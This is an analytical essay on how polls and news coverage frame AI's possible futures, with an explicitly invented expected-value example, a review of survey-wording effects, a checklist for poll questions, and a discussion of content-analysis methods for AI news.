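The policies, probabilities and values in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Value | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad benefit | 100 | 35% | 45% |
| Mixed outcome | 60 | 30% | 35% |
| Disempowerment | 10 | 20% | 8% |
| Misuse catastrophe, with survivors | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Extinction | 0 | 5% | 7% |

Someone who counts only survival will choose A, which gives people a 95% chance against B's 93%. The full list favors B:

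A: 0.35 × 100 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 55.5

B: 0.45 × 100 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.07 × 0 = 67.05

"Survival" fails both conditions of the test. The futures in it range in value from 5 to 100, and the policies change their proportions. Disempowerment makes up about 21% of the surviving futures under A and 9% under B, and the average value of survival rises from 58.42 to 72.10. A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* separates B's effect on the chance of survival from its effect on the quality of survival:

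(0.93 − 0.95) × 58.42 + 0.93 × (72.10 − 58.42) ≈ −1.17 + 12.72 = 11.55

B loses 1.17 points from its extra risk of extinction but gains 12.72 from better futures if humanity survives. A debate about extinction alone would leave out that gain.

The result depends on giving extinction a value of 0, only 10 points below disempowerment. If extinction has the value x, A wins when:

55.5 + 0.05x > 67.05 + 0.07x, so x < −577.5

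The original scale is more extreme than it seems, so −577.5 is not as absurdly low as it may look. Someone who used the original scale would be indifferent between certain disempowerment and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of broad benefit. At −577.5, the same person would refuse the gamble if the chance of extinction were above about 13%. Plenty of people would probably refuse at a lower risk. For them A is the right choice, and they would also choose it if they counted only survival.

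People who insist on considering only two outcomes can end up with a policy that is worse by their own values if they care a lot about how survivors live. Their critics can also go wrong by assuming that a longer list of outcomes must change the decision, when it doesn't for someone who gives extinction enough weight.

Concern for future generations doesn't by itself justify that weight. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that even a tiny cut in existential risk could have a very high expected value, because so much is at stake. But permanent disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe, and could destroy much of the same future value. A person who puts extinction hundreds of points below it has to care a great deal about people being alive, even without power.

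Two groups can also work with the original values if broad benefit and mixed outcomes form one group and the other three outcomes form the other. The better group then has a 65% chance under A and 80% under B, which gives the same ranking as the full list. This works because the values in the worse group differ by only 10 points, and broad benefit makes up about the same share of the better group under both policies, 54% and 56%. The grouping is close to Bostrom's division. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* similarly defends Maxipok as a heuristic that could be quite valuable even if its strict form is false.

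This grouping can also give the wrong answer. If extinction is worth −600, A scores 25.5 and B scores 25.05, so A is slightly better. Someone using the new grouping would still choose B, while someone counting only survival would correctly choose A.

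## Asking the public

How possible futures should be grouped depends on whose values are used, and most people never publish theirs, so pollsters have to ask. Pollsters also choose which answers people can give, so their polls can show two camps that don't exist or hide a real disagreement.

### Two answers, three answers or five

A forced-choice question offers two opposed answers and no middle one. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked one in a survey published on 30 March. Respondents had to say whether AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, or more harm than good. The sample was 1,397 US adults, according to TechSpot.

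Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a question that offered a third answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The scale in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle and "not sure" as a separate option. The center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July.

| | Quinnipiac | Gallup | Annenberg |
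|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Respondents' daily lives | Society in general | The United States over the next 10 years |
| More good, or positive | 34% | 9% | 18% |
| More harm, or negative | 55% | 39% | 39% |
| Equal | Not offered | 52% | 35% |
| Not sure, or no answer | 11% | – | 8% |

Going by Quinnipiac's figures, most Americans expect harm. Going by Gallup's, most see a balance. It is tempting to subtract one column from the other to find out what Gallup's middle group would say if nobody offered it a middle:

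More good: 34 − 9 = 25 points

More harm: 55 − 39 = 16 points

Undecided: 11 − 0 = 11 points

The three add up to Gallup's 52%. By this calculation, nearly half of the people in the middle lean toward good and fewer than a third toward harm.

The subtraction doesn't work because the two organizations asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do to daily life, while Gallup reports what people think it *does* to society. The surveys also came out about four months apart.

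Survey answers about AI's impact depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. They asked the same people about AI's impact on society and on themselves over the next 20 years, with the same answer options. For society, 16% expected a positive impact, 40% a negative one and 31% an equal mix, and 13% weren't sure. For themselves, the figures were 23%, 31%, 27% and 19%. The share expecting a positive impact was 7 points higher for themselves than for society, and the share expecting a negative one was 9 points lower.

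Applying the same shift to Gallup's figures gives a rough estimate of what Gallup would have found if it had asked about daily life: 16% more good than harm, 30% more harm than good, and 54% equal amounts. Subtracting these from Quinnipiac's figures moves 18 points of the middle group to good, 25 to harm and 11 to undecided, so the middle now leans toward harm. Neither calculation is reliable enough to settle which way these people lean, since this one adjustment reverses the first result.

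In national surveys in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a random half of each sample a question with a middle option and the other half the same question without it. Many more people chose the middle when it was offered, but the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same.

An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, fits that pattern. When voters compared AI's benefits with its costs, 34% said the benefits were greater, 57% said the costs were, and 9% chose neither. When they gave their general view of AI, 26% were favorable and 46% negative, leaving 28% who were neither. The group in between was about three times as large on the second question, but the negative share of those who took a side was nearly the same, at 63% on the first question and 64% on the second. The same people answered both questions,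 though the questions aren't identical.

Gallup and Quinnipiac don't fit the pattern. Among people who took a side, 81% chose harm in Gallup's poll and 62% in Quinnipiac's, a difference of 19 points. In Pew's survey, asking about respondents themselves instead of society lowered the same figure by 14 points, from 71% to 57%. Most of the difference between Gallup and Quinnipiac is therefore probably due to whom the questions asked about. Quinnipiac's lack of a middle option explains why so many more people took a side in its poll.

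A scale with more steps also means fewer people choose the middle answer, because someone who sees mostly harm and a little good can answer "somewhat negative". In Annenberg's survey, 28% chose one of the two "somewhat" answers. Only 8% chose "very positive" and 21% "very negative", so about seven in ten adults chose neither extreme.

The margins of error in these polls are a few points, much less than the effect of changing the question, and they aren't always comparable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of 2.9 points for 2,140 adults, whereas Public First gave 2.2 points for a slightly smaller sample in a poll for Politico. Public First's figure is what the textbook formula gives for a simple random sample of that size. Weighting a sample to match the population usually makes the true margin larger, so the smaller figure isn't evidence of a better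 poll.

### What people in the middle think

People who answer "equal" can expect large benefits and large harms, expect little of either, or just want to finish the survey quickly. Pollsters can tell these people apart by asking about good and bad results separately. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans expected AI to have harmful unintended results and 51.7% expected valuable ones. Those figures add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% of respondents must have expected both, and a forced choice would have counted each of them on only one side.

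Asking about separate areas of life has a similar effect. Annenberg asked about 13 areas over two surveys. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For personal privacy, the figures were 6% and 69%. A person who holds both majority views has quite definite opinions about AI and could reasonably sum them up as "equal". But optimists outnumbered pessimists only on medical research, so it would be wrong to describe the public as evenly balanced.

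*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll from April in which voters thought, by a margin of 50 points, that AI hurts privacy. The margin was 35 points for the creation of American jobs and only 5 for people's daily lives.

Some of the people in the middle would give a different answer on another day. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer. Among those who gave an opinion both times, the correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second. This suggests that people weren't answering at random, but many changed their answers. The share expecting a negative impact hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error.

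People who use AI a lot were also more likely to choose the middle answer. Among Annenberg's heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% expected a positive impact, 29% expected a negative one and 37% answered "equal". Among people who hadn't used it, those figures were 9%, 54% and 22%, and 15% weren't sure. Using AI may make people like it, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Democrats and Republicans differed less. About 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact, and "equal" was the most common answer in both parties.

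### What people take "AI" to mean

People answering a poll about AI can have different things in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research group Second Raven asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured something futuristic that they didn't use.

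People's views of AI depended more on whether they considered its effects on individuals or on society than on which product they pictured. About 64% had considered only effects on individuals, and 62% of this group agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while 10% disagreed. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs. In that group, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

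Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. That conclusion is too strong, because the interviews came after the answers. Someone who already disliked AI might well have cited jobs or surveillance only when asked to explain why. A better test would randomly assign half the sample to think about their own lives and the other half to think about society. Pew's comparison comes close to this design and also finds a gap, though a much smaller one.

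Second Raven offers this explanation for two 2025 polls that seemed to contradict each other. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, with 42% seeing more benefits and 41% more drawbacks, while Pew found 50% concerned about AI and 10% excited. But when Second Raven repeated the Ipsos question, it got 50% and 20%, with the remaining 30% agreeing with neither side. So some of the difference probably comes from the answer options or the sample.

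The way a question defines AI can affect the answers even more. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 46% expected equal amounts and 41% expected more harm. That April, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked a similar question with more answer options and estimated 48% for more good, 19% for equal amounts and 31% for more harm. It suggested that the extra options had drawn people away from the middle answer. But that alone should have increased the shares on both sides, and the share expecting more harm fell by 10 points, so something else must have differed too. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which could bring a hostile robot to mind. The samples also differed, and Rethink Priorities did not attribute the gap to any one cause. Both polls are too old to show what people think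 now, but the 39-point gap in the "more good" answer is a reason for caution when comparing polls that define AI differently.

In Britain, *The UK AI Compass* asked people to describe AI in their own words. They described it in terms of brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians tended to talk about journeys, races and war.

### Polls about extinction

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation. It asked how large the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

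A reporter can truthfully take 17%, 37% or 63% from this scale, depending on where they draw the line. The 63% figure, which news reports rounded to two-thirds, counts everyone who sees at least a moderate risk. A person can consider a risk moderate without being terrified of it, as most drivers do.

The Politico figures also have no time frame. YouGov had recently asked about extinction from AI without giving a deadline when Rethink Priorities tested the effect of adding one in 2023. In the YouGov survey, 44% of Americans called extinction very or somewhat likely. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The two organizations used different scales, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the deadline, but the 10-year and 50-year figures come from the same survey and can be compared directly.

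Questions about concern are even harder to interpret. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone could be very concerned because they think extinction is likely, because they think it would be terrible even if it is unlikely, or because they often worry about it. Rethink Priorities had criticized a similar YouGov question for this ambiguity, and in its own survey 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Public alarm has very likely grown since then, but "concerned" could still mean any of the three.

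Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a magazine. In the poll, 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is a harsh reading, because a voter who worries about AI, rent and health care has to leave one out, and rent is a more immediate problem. The figures still suggest that many people who think extinction is likely don't treat it as urgent.

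Most people also have a greater worry about AI than extinction. Quinnipiac asked in September whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing it. Misuse by humans was the choice of 52%, and autonomous agents of 33%. Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. This question also forces a choice, so it can't show how many people fear both about equally. But it includes misuse, which the usual two-outcome debate leaves out.

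### Stopping, slowing down and carrying on

Polls on what to do about AI have the same problem. Politico's respondents could say that AI is already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the potential benefits. The pause was chosen by 48% and continuing by 31%. Each answer combines a policy with a reason for it, so someone who wants a pause but thinks today's AI isn't good enough yet has no accurate answer to choose.

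Two weeks later, Quinnipiac published a question with four options. It found that 47% of Americans wanted companies to slow down development of powerful AI, and about 30% wanted them to stop until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported from its own September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked a starker question in November and got a higher figure. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 58% of about 2,000 adults said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had found even more support for an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe.

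| Pollster | What respondents considered | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping until a safety evaluation, against slowing down and two other options | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing, against continuing | 48% |
| Blue Rose, November 2026 | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until proof of safety | Just under two-thirds |

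The questions in the table are too different to show whether support for stopping has risen or fallen over time. Stopping until an evaluation was less popular than pushing a button, even though it is a milder policy. This is most likely because Quinnipiac also offered people the choice of slowing down.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If about 64% supported a pause and 73% supported slow development, at least 37% supported both. Those answers don't necessarily conflict, since many people would accept either policy in place of the existing one. A question that made them choose between the two would have divided people who agree that the existing policy should change.

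Poll questions about safety and innovation usually make people choose between the two. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in September said that safety matters more than staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% said the reverse. Fox News had found much the same in December 2025, when eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

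A middle option probably wouldn't overturn such lopsided results, but they don't measure how much innovation people would give up, or whether people think they would have to give up any. In the September poll that Labow describes, the AP-NORC Center let people rate each priority separately. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to both of these and to promoting innovation, but they disagreed about the environment and about competition with other countries. These answers would be more useful to a politician looking for a compromise than an 81% to 14% split.

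The AP-NORC poll also asked about the pace of AI in general. About 64% of adults said that AI in the United States is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Seven months earlier, Pew had asked a very similar question that also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 63% had said "too quickly". The extra option and the alarming events of September, which fell between the two polls, seem to have made little difference to the majority.

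The wording of a forced choice can also favor one side. In March 2026, Blue Rose asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, or give technology companies incentives to keep innovating and outcompete the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Gizmodo reports that nearly 60% chose helping the workers.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks this survey at length. ITIF, a think tank that generally favors new technology, points out that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies. Both options do have a downside, since helping workers meant limiting companies' profits, but most people would rather see a company lose profits than a neighbor lose a job. ITIF also notes that the last slide of Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) presents the messages that most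 increase support for Democrats. The slides also open in the language of a political campaign, describing a system "already rigged for the elite."

ITIF is right about the wording, but its own choice of headline is no better. It objects that the slides led with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and says the real public mood is the near-tie between the 44% who are optimistic about AI's future and the 41% who are pessimistic. These results come from different questions, and a person can be hopeful about AI while thinking superintelligence would be mostly harmful.

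### Six mindsets and six forced choices

The best-known attempt to get beyond two camps is *The UK AI Compass*, in which Stone (2026) complains that polls on AI tend to measure only whether people are excited or afraid. His research organization, Diffusion, held five focus groups and surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025, with YouGov collecting the data. The weighted sample was equivalent to 2,774 people.

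Stone sorted people into six mindsets based on how concerned and how excited they were about AI, who they thought would win and lose from it, and whether they thought change was too fast. He reports that these mindsets predict people's views on policy, their votes and their reactions to messages better than any single demographic trait, such as age or class.

That is useful to a campaign, but it isn't strong evidence that Britain contains six kinds of people. Methods for dividing a sample into groups generally produce as many groups as the analyst chooses, and another analyst might have chosen four or nine. It also isn't surprising that attitudes to AI predict opinions on AI policy better than age does. It is more impressive that the groups predict votes, because party preference wasn't used to form them.

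Stone's survey also includes the kind of question he criticizes. Respondents chose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects: independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital ID and access to National Health Service (NHS) data. According to the summary, people chose safety every time. On four of the six subjects, the margin was between three to one and seven to one. The public was close to evenly split on digital ID and NHS data, with a gap of only seven points on NHS data. Stone calls NHS data the one trade-off where the country is genuinely divided. He warns that it could become a yes-or-no question of identity, but his own survey already presents it as a choice between two options.

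He argues that the wording of the questions doesn't explain the demand for regulation, since other British polls with different wording found the same. In his survey, 85% wanted stronger laws and 10% preferred voluntary guidelines for industry. In earlier surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute, support for regulation rose from 62% to 72%. The agreement between these polls is good evidence that most people want regulation, but weaker evidence for the 85% figure, because people who want some new laws and some voluntary rules had to choose between them.

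For anyone who wants to ask about several futures, the most helpful part of the survey is a chart that separates how likely people think a risk is from how much it concerns them. Loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs scored high on both. AI-assisted biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons caused a lot of concern but seemed less likely. A single question about fear would have grouped all four risks together.

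### Asking about several futures

In November, Blue Rose asked Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo, who reports the results, concludes that people are rejecting "AI gone right". In the poll, 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. About 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI.

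If futures are sorted only into "extinction" and "everything went well", advocates of a world without work would put it in the second group, but most respondents wouldn't. The poll also shows a position between accepting and rejecting superintelligence. Only 45% of respondents wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, so at least 14% rejected a world run by such AI without ruling out its existence.

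It is less clear what people were opposing. "A world without work" could mean a long paid holiday or permanent unemployment, and a person might enjoy the first and reject the second. Blue Rose had earlier asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they want the gains shared broadly and equally, so they evidently care who gets the money. A pollster could find out how much they care by telling a random half of the sample that everyone would keep their present income.

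The phrase "a world run by superintelligent AI" also doesn't specify whether people chose the arrangement or could end it, which is the difference between broad benefit and takeover in the working list of outcomes. Teslo may be right that people sense they would gradually lose their influence in such futures, but a person could also say no because they doubt the AI would be competent, or because films have made them wary of it. An open question afterward would let people give their own reasons, which they usually know better than a commentator does.

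For Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 voters answered an open question in April about what people should do to earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Some wrote about care and human connection, some about skilled trades, and some questioned whether people should have to earn their income at all. Few pollsters would have offered those three answers as the options in a multiple-choice question.

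More concrete questions, such as those about particular decisions, are also harder to misread. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. About 72% had used at least one major AI tool, and 27% used AI every day. These results are about the closest the polls come to measuring gradual disempowerment, and they show that people distinguish between using AI and letting it make decisions on its own.

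Survey questions can also show how bad an outcome people expect. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten British people were worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, half the public expected something worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. A yes-or-no question about economic harm would have grouped people who expect a bad year with those who expect riots.

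Putting these methods together, a pollster could ask: "How likely is each of these in the United States by 2045?" The answers would be very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely, not at all likely and not sure. In everyday words, the seven outcomes from the working list might be:

- AI is a useful tool but hasn't changed the country very much.
- AI has made most people better off, and people still make the important decisions or have chosen to let AI make some of them.
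- AI has made the country richer but left many people worse off.
- Criminals, terrorists or hostile governments have used AI to cause a disaster.
- A small group has used AI to take lasting control of the country.
- Ordinary people have slowly lost their say over the economy and government because AI does what they used to do.
- AI systems have taken control against people's wishes.

The computer should shuffle the order of the futures. A separate question should ask whether AI will have killed most people. Respondents could then rate how good or bad each future would be, so that the pollster learns what they value as well as what they expect. Questions about laws should come last, because reading about coups and disasters may change what people want to ban.

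Expert panels can divide 100% among outcomes, but that is a lot to ask of someone in a phone survey. Rating each future separately is easier, though a gloomy respondent can then call all of them very likely. A final question asking which single future is most likely would make that respondent choose one, and it would give reporters percentages that can't add up to more than 100%.

Many respondents will be thinking about these futures for the first time. Rethink Priorities worried that polls on unfamiliar subjects collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because someone asked. One remedy is a deliberative poll, in which organizers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Citizens' assemblies also have participants write recommendations. Focus groups like Stone's are quicker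 and can reveal how people reason, but they involve too few people to estimate how common a view is.

Deliberation shows what people might think after some study, which isn't what voters think on election day. It also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the briefing papers. If those papers present AI's future as paradise or extinction, participants will probably discuss it in those terms.

### A checklist for poll questions

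This list works for someone writing a question and for someone deciding whether to believe the result.

1. Find the full question and every answer option. A headline percentage without them is nearly useless.
2. Check whose life the question is about. Answers about oneself tend to be more hopeful than answers about society.
3. Look for a definition of AI. "Chatbots such as ChatGPT" and "computers that can think for themselves" will get different answers.
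4. Make sure that people who expect both good and harm can say so, and keep them apart from people who aren't sure.
5. Ask about likelihood, concern and policy separately. "Concerned" could mean any of several things.
6. Give a date and say what happens to people. "Destroy humanity" within 10 years and "threaten survival" someday are different predictions.
7. Take the reasons out of the answers. If an option includes "because" or "even if", check that the other one carries a similar burden.
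8. For policy, offer something between stopping and carrying on, or let people rate each policy separately.
9. See which answers the headline added together. "At least moderate" and "very or somewhat" can turn a minority with strong views into a majority.
10. Compare results over time only if the wording and options stayed the same. Quinnipiac repeated its daily-life question, so the rise in "more harm" from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 is meaningful, as is the lack of much change by September, when it was 53%.
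11. If the wording might matter, give two versions to random halves of the sample and publish both results.

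## Checking what news coverage says

Critics often accuse the press of describing only two futures for AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) lists the "dualistic portrayal" of AI as utopia or dystopia among the stories that pervade public debate. In *VET*, the computer scientist Morris (2026) writes that American news and social media present "polarized caricatures" of AI. Testing such claims requires content analysis, in which researchers code many texts by fixed rules and count the results.

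### How to run the test

A study's result depends on which articles it counts. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. It included an article only if a database listed AI as a main subject and the title or first paragraph discussed it, which left 208 articles. Looser rules bring in unrelated stories. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) searched 12 outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, some of them about Air India. Only 8,924 passed its test for being mainly about AI.

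If there are too many articles to read, the researcher should draw a random sample from the full list. Articles can also be lost when their text is collected. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) had web addresses for 163,314 articles but could retrieve the text of only 42,853, about 26%, because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing content. If newspapers that charge readers cover AI differently from free ones, the remaining articles give a skewed picture of the coverage.

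The coding rules must allow the claim to be disproved. For each article, coders can record separately whether it describes an extremely good future brought about by AI and whether it describes a catastrophic one. If the press offers only utopia or doom, few articles will describe neither. Coders can also record which of the seven outcomes in the working list each article mentions. The rules also need to cover hard cases, such as an article that quotes a prediction of extinction to dispute it.

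At least two people should then code some of the same articles without consulting each other. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose each coder marks 5% of articles as mentioning extinction, entirely at random. They will still agree on about 90% of articles, because both will usually answer no:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Researchers therefore correct for chance. If two real coders agree on 95% of articles, their corrected score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is:

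(0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

That is poor, since researchers usually aim for about 0.8. The three graduate students who coded for Vicsek and colleagues generally scored higher than that. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) report 0.70 for their coders' choice of frame, using a formula that assumes guessing coders would choose every category equally often. The two coders in the example would score 0.90 by that formula, so it's worth checking which formula a study used.

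The last step is to count the articles that present only paradise or ruin and to report the uncertainty. If 10 out of 100 randomly chosen articles do this, the true share is probably between about 5% and 18%. That would be precise enough to reject the claim that nearly all coverage does.

### Shortcuts that can decide the result

Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, mentions early research on British headlines about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It found that the headlines alternated between presenting solutions to society's problems and warning of imminent danger. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, examined 240 whole articles on the subject from the British press of 2023 and found that they often paired the benefits with the risks. Both findings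 can be true, because a headline has room for only one outcome while the article under it can cover several. Headlines are much faster to read than articles, and they are worth studying because many people read nothing else, but the first finding applies only to headlines.

Selecting articles by keyword can cause a bigger error. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI, and 50 contain the word "existential". Of these, 30 discuss human extinction and 20 discuss something else, such as an existential threat to publishers. A researcher who collects only the 50 will report that 60% of the coverage is about extinction. The true figure is 3%, or higher if other articles discuss extinction without using that word. Graves-Sandriman also used word lists, with 235 words and phrases, but checked the matches by hand and removed those that an article had negated, questioned or applied to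 something else.

The choice of topic can do the same in the other direction. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, from 2020, includes a count of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health research and care, of which 78 portrayed AI as a hopeful development and only four were negative. That is a fair description of health stories, but anyone who took it for AI coverage in general would conclude that newspapers rarely criticize AI.

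Scores for positive and negative tone are easy to misinterpret. Piper and Pearman had language models rate each article, and estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. This gap alone doesn't show that North American coverage is unusually gloomy about AI, because the North American articles that turned up in the same search without being mainly about AI were negative even more often, at 40.8%. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to teach a cautionary lesson about AI, but that gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone.

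The scoring method also affects whether coverage appears favorable. Zai and colleagues had people and a computer program classify the same articles. For the frames that could be for or against AI, the people found mostly favorable positions and the program found mostly unfavorable ones. Zai and colleagues attributed this to the program's reliance on combinations of words without their context. For example, an article about software that detects tumors early is full of grim words, even if it favors AI. In Graves-Sandriman's sample, even two word counts gave conflicting results, with positive words more common than negative ones but concerns more common than benefits.

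A single score also doesn't show when an article mentions both benefits and costs. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits were more prominent in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, but at least 49% mentioned both. Only 18% mentioned benefits alone, and 15% costs alone. Negative articles were usually about harms much less severe than the end of the world.

### What the studies found

These five studies cover different countries and years, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

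| Study | Coverage | Articles | Place of extreme futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, November 2020 to November 2022 | 1,588 | About 16% of frames |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 | Threat to humanity in only a few articles |
| Allaham and colleagues | National outlets in 27 countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | 42,853 | Existential risks fifth of six kinds of risk |
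| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions, January 2022 to September 2024 | 8,924 | Not counted; caution and innovation together make up half |
| Graves-Sandriman | UK press on generative AI, March to December 2023 | 240 | Existential threat among the two main concerns |

Zai and colleagues come closest to counting two-outcome framing directly. They sampled a quality paper and a tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. One of their six frames, "boon and bane", covers portrayals of AI as a cure-all and as the downfall of humanity. It made up 1,079 of the 6,841 frames they coded. About 12% of all frames were euphoric and 4% apocalyptic. The most common frame, at more than a third of the total, covered practical help with everyday problems or specific dangers such as crime.

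That is strong evidence against "only utopia or doom", but the average article had more than four frames, so the extreme 16% of frames could be spread over as many as 68% of the articles or concentrated in far fewer. A euphoric sentence also doesn't mean an article presents a choice between paradise and ruin, since the article may never mention ruin.

Coverage in the three American dailies was less speculative. Vicsek and colleagues found that 90% of articles focused on the present and only five were exclusively about the future. Just five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

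The overall lead for benefits came largely from *The Wall Street Journal*, which published 100 of the 208 articles and emphasized benefits in 58% of them. The figure was 38% at *The New York Times* and 29% at *The Washington Post*, where costs were more prominent. Weighting each paper equally would have produced almost a tie, with about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

The people a journalist quotes also seem to matter. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasized benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company. Zai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the boon and bane frame. Business people used it euphorically 87% of the time, whereas 44% of its uses by interest groups,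 citizens and non-scientific experts were apocalyptic. But journalists supplied nearly 63% of all frames in their own voice, so their sources can't fully account for the balance.

Earlier research described the press as friendlier to AI. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In British coverage from 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. These findings are fairly compatible with the caution that Vicsek and colleagues describe. An article can be positive, economic and cautious if it says that a product saves a company money but also makes clumsy mistakes and won't change the world.

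João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, found a different pattern in AI coverage by *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. Their paper *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, a pattern it calls "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers also expressed existential fears, comparing AI to nuclear weapons and climate change.

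Describing AI as inevitable leaves the outcome open but rules out not building or deploying the technology. Magalhães argues that this framing served the interests of big technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. His criticism would apply even to a newspaper that described all seven outcomes in the working list, if it presented AI as inevitable.

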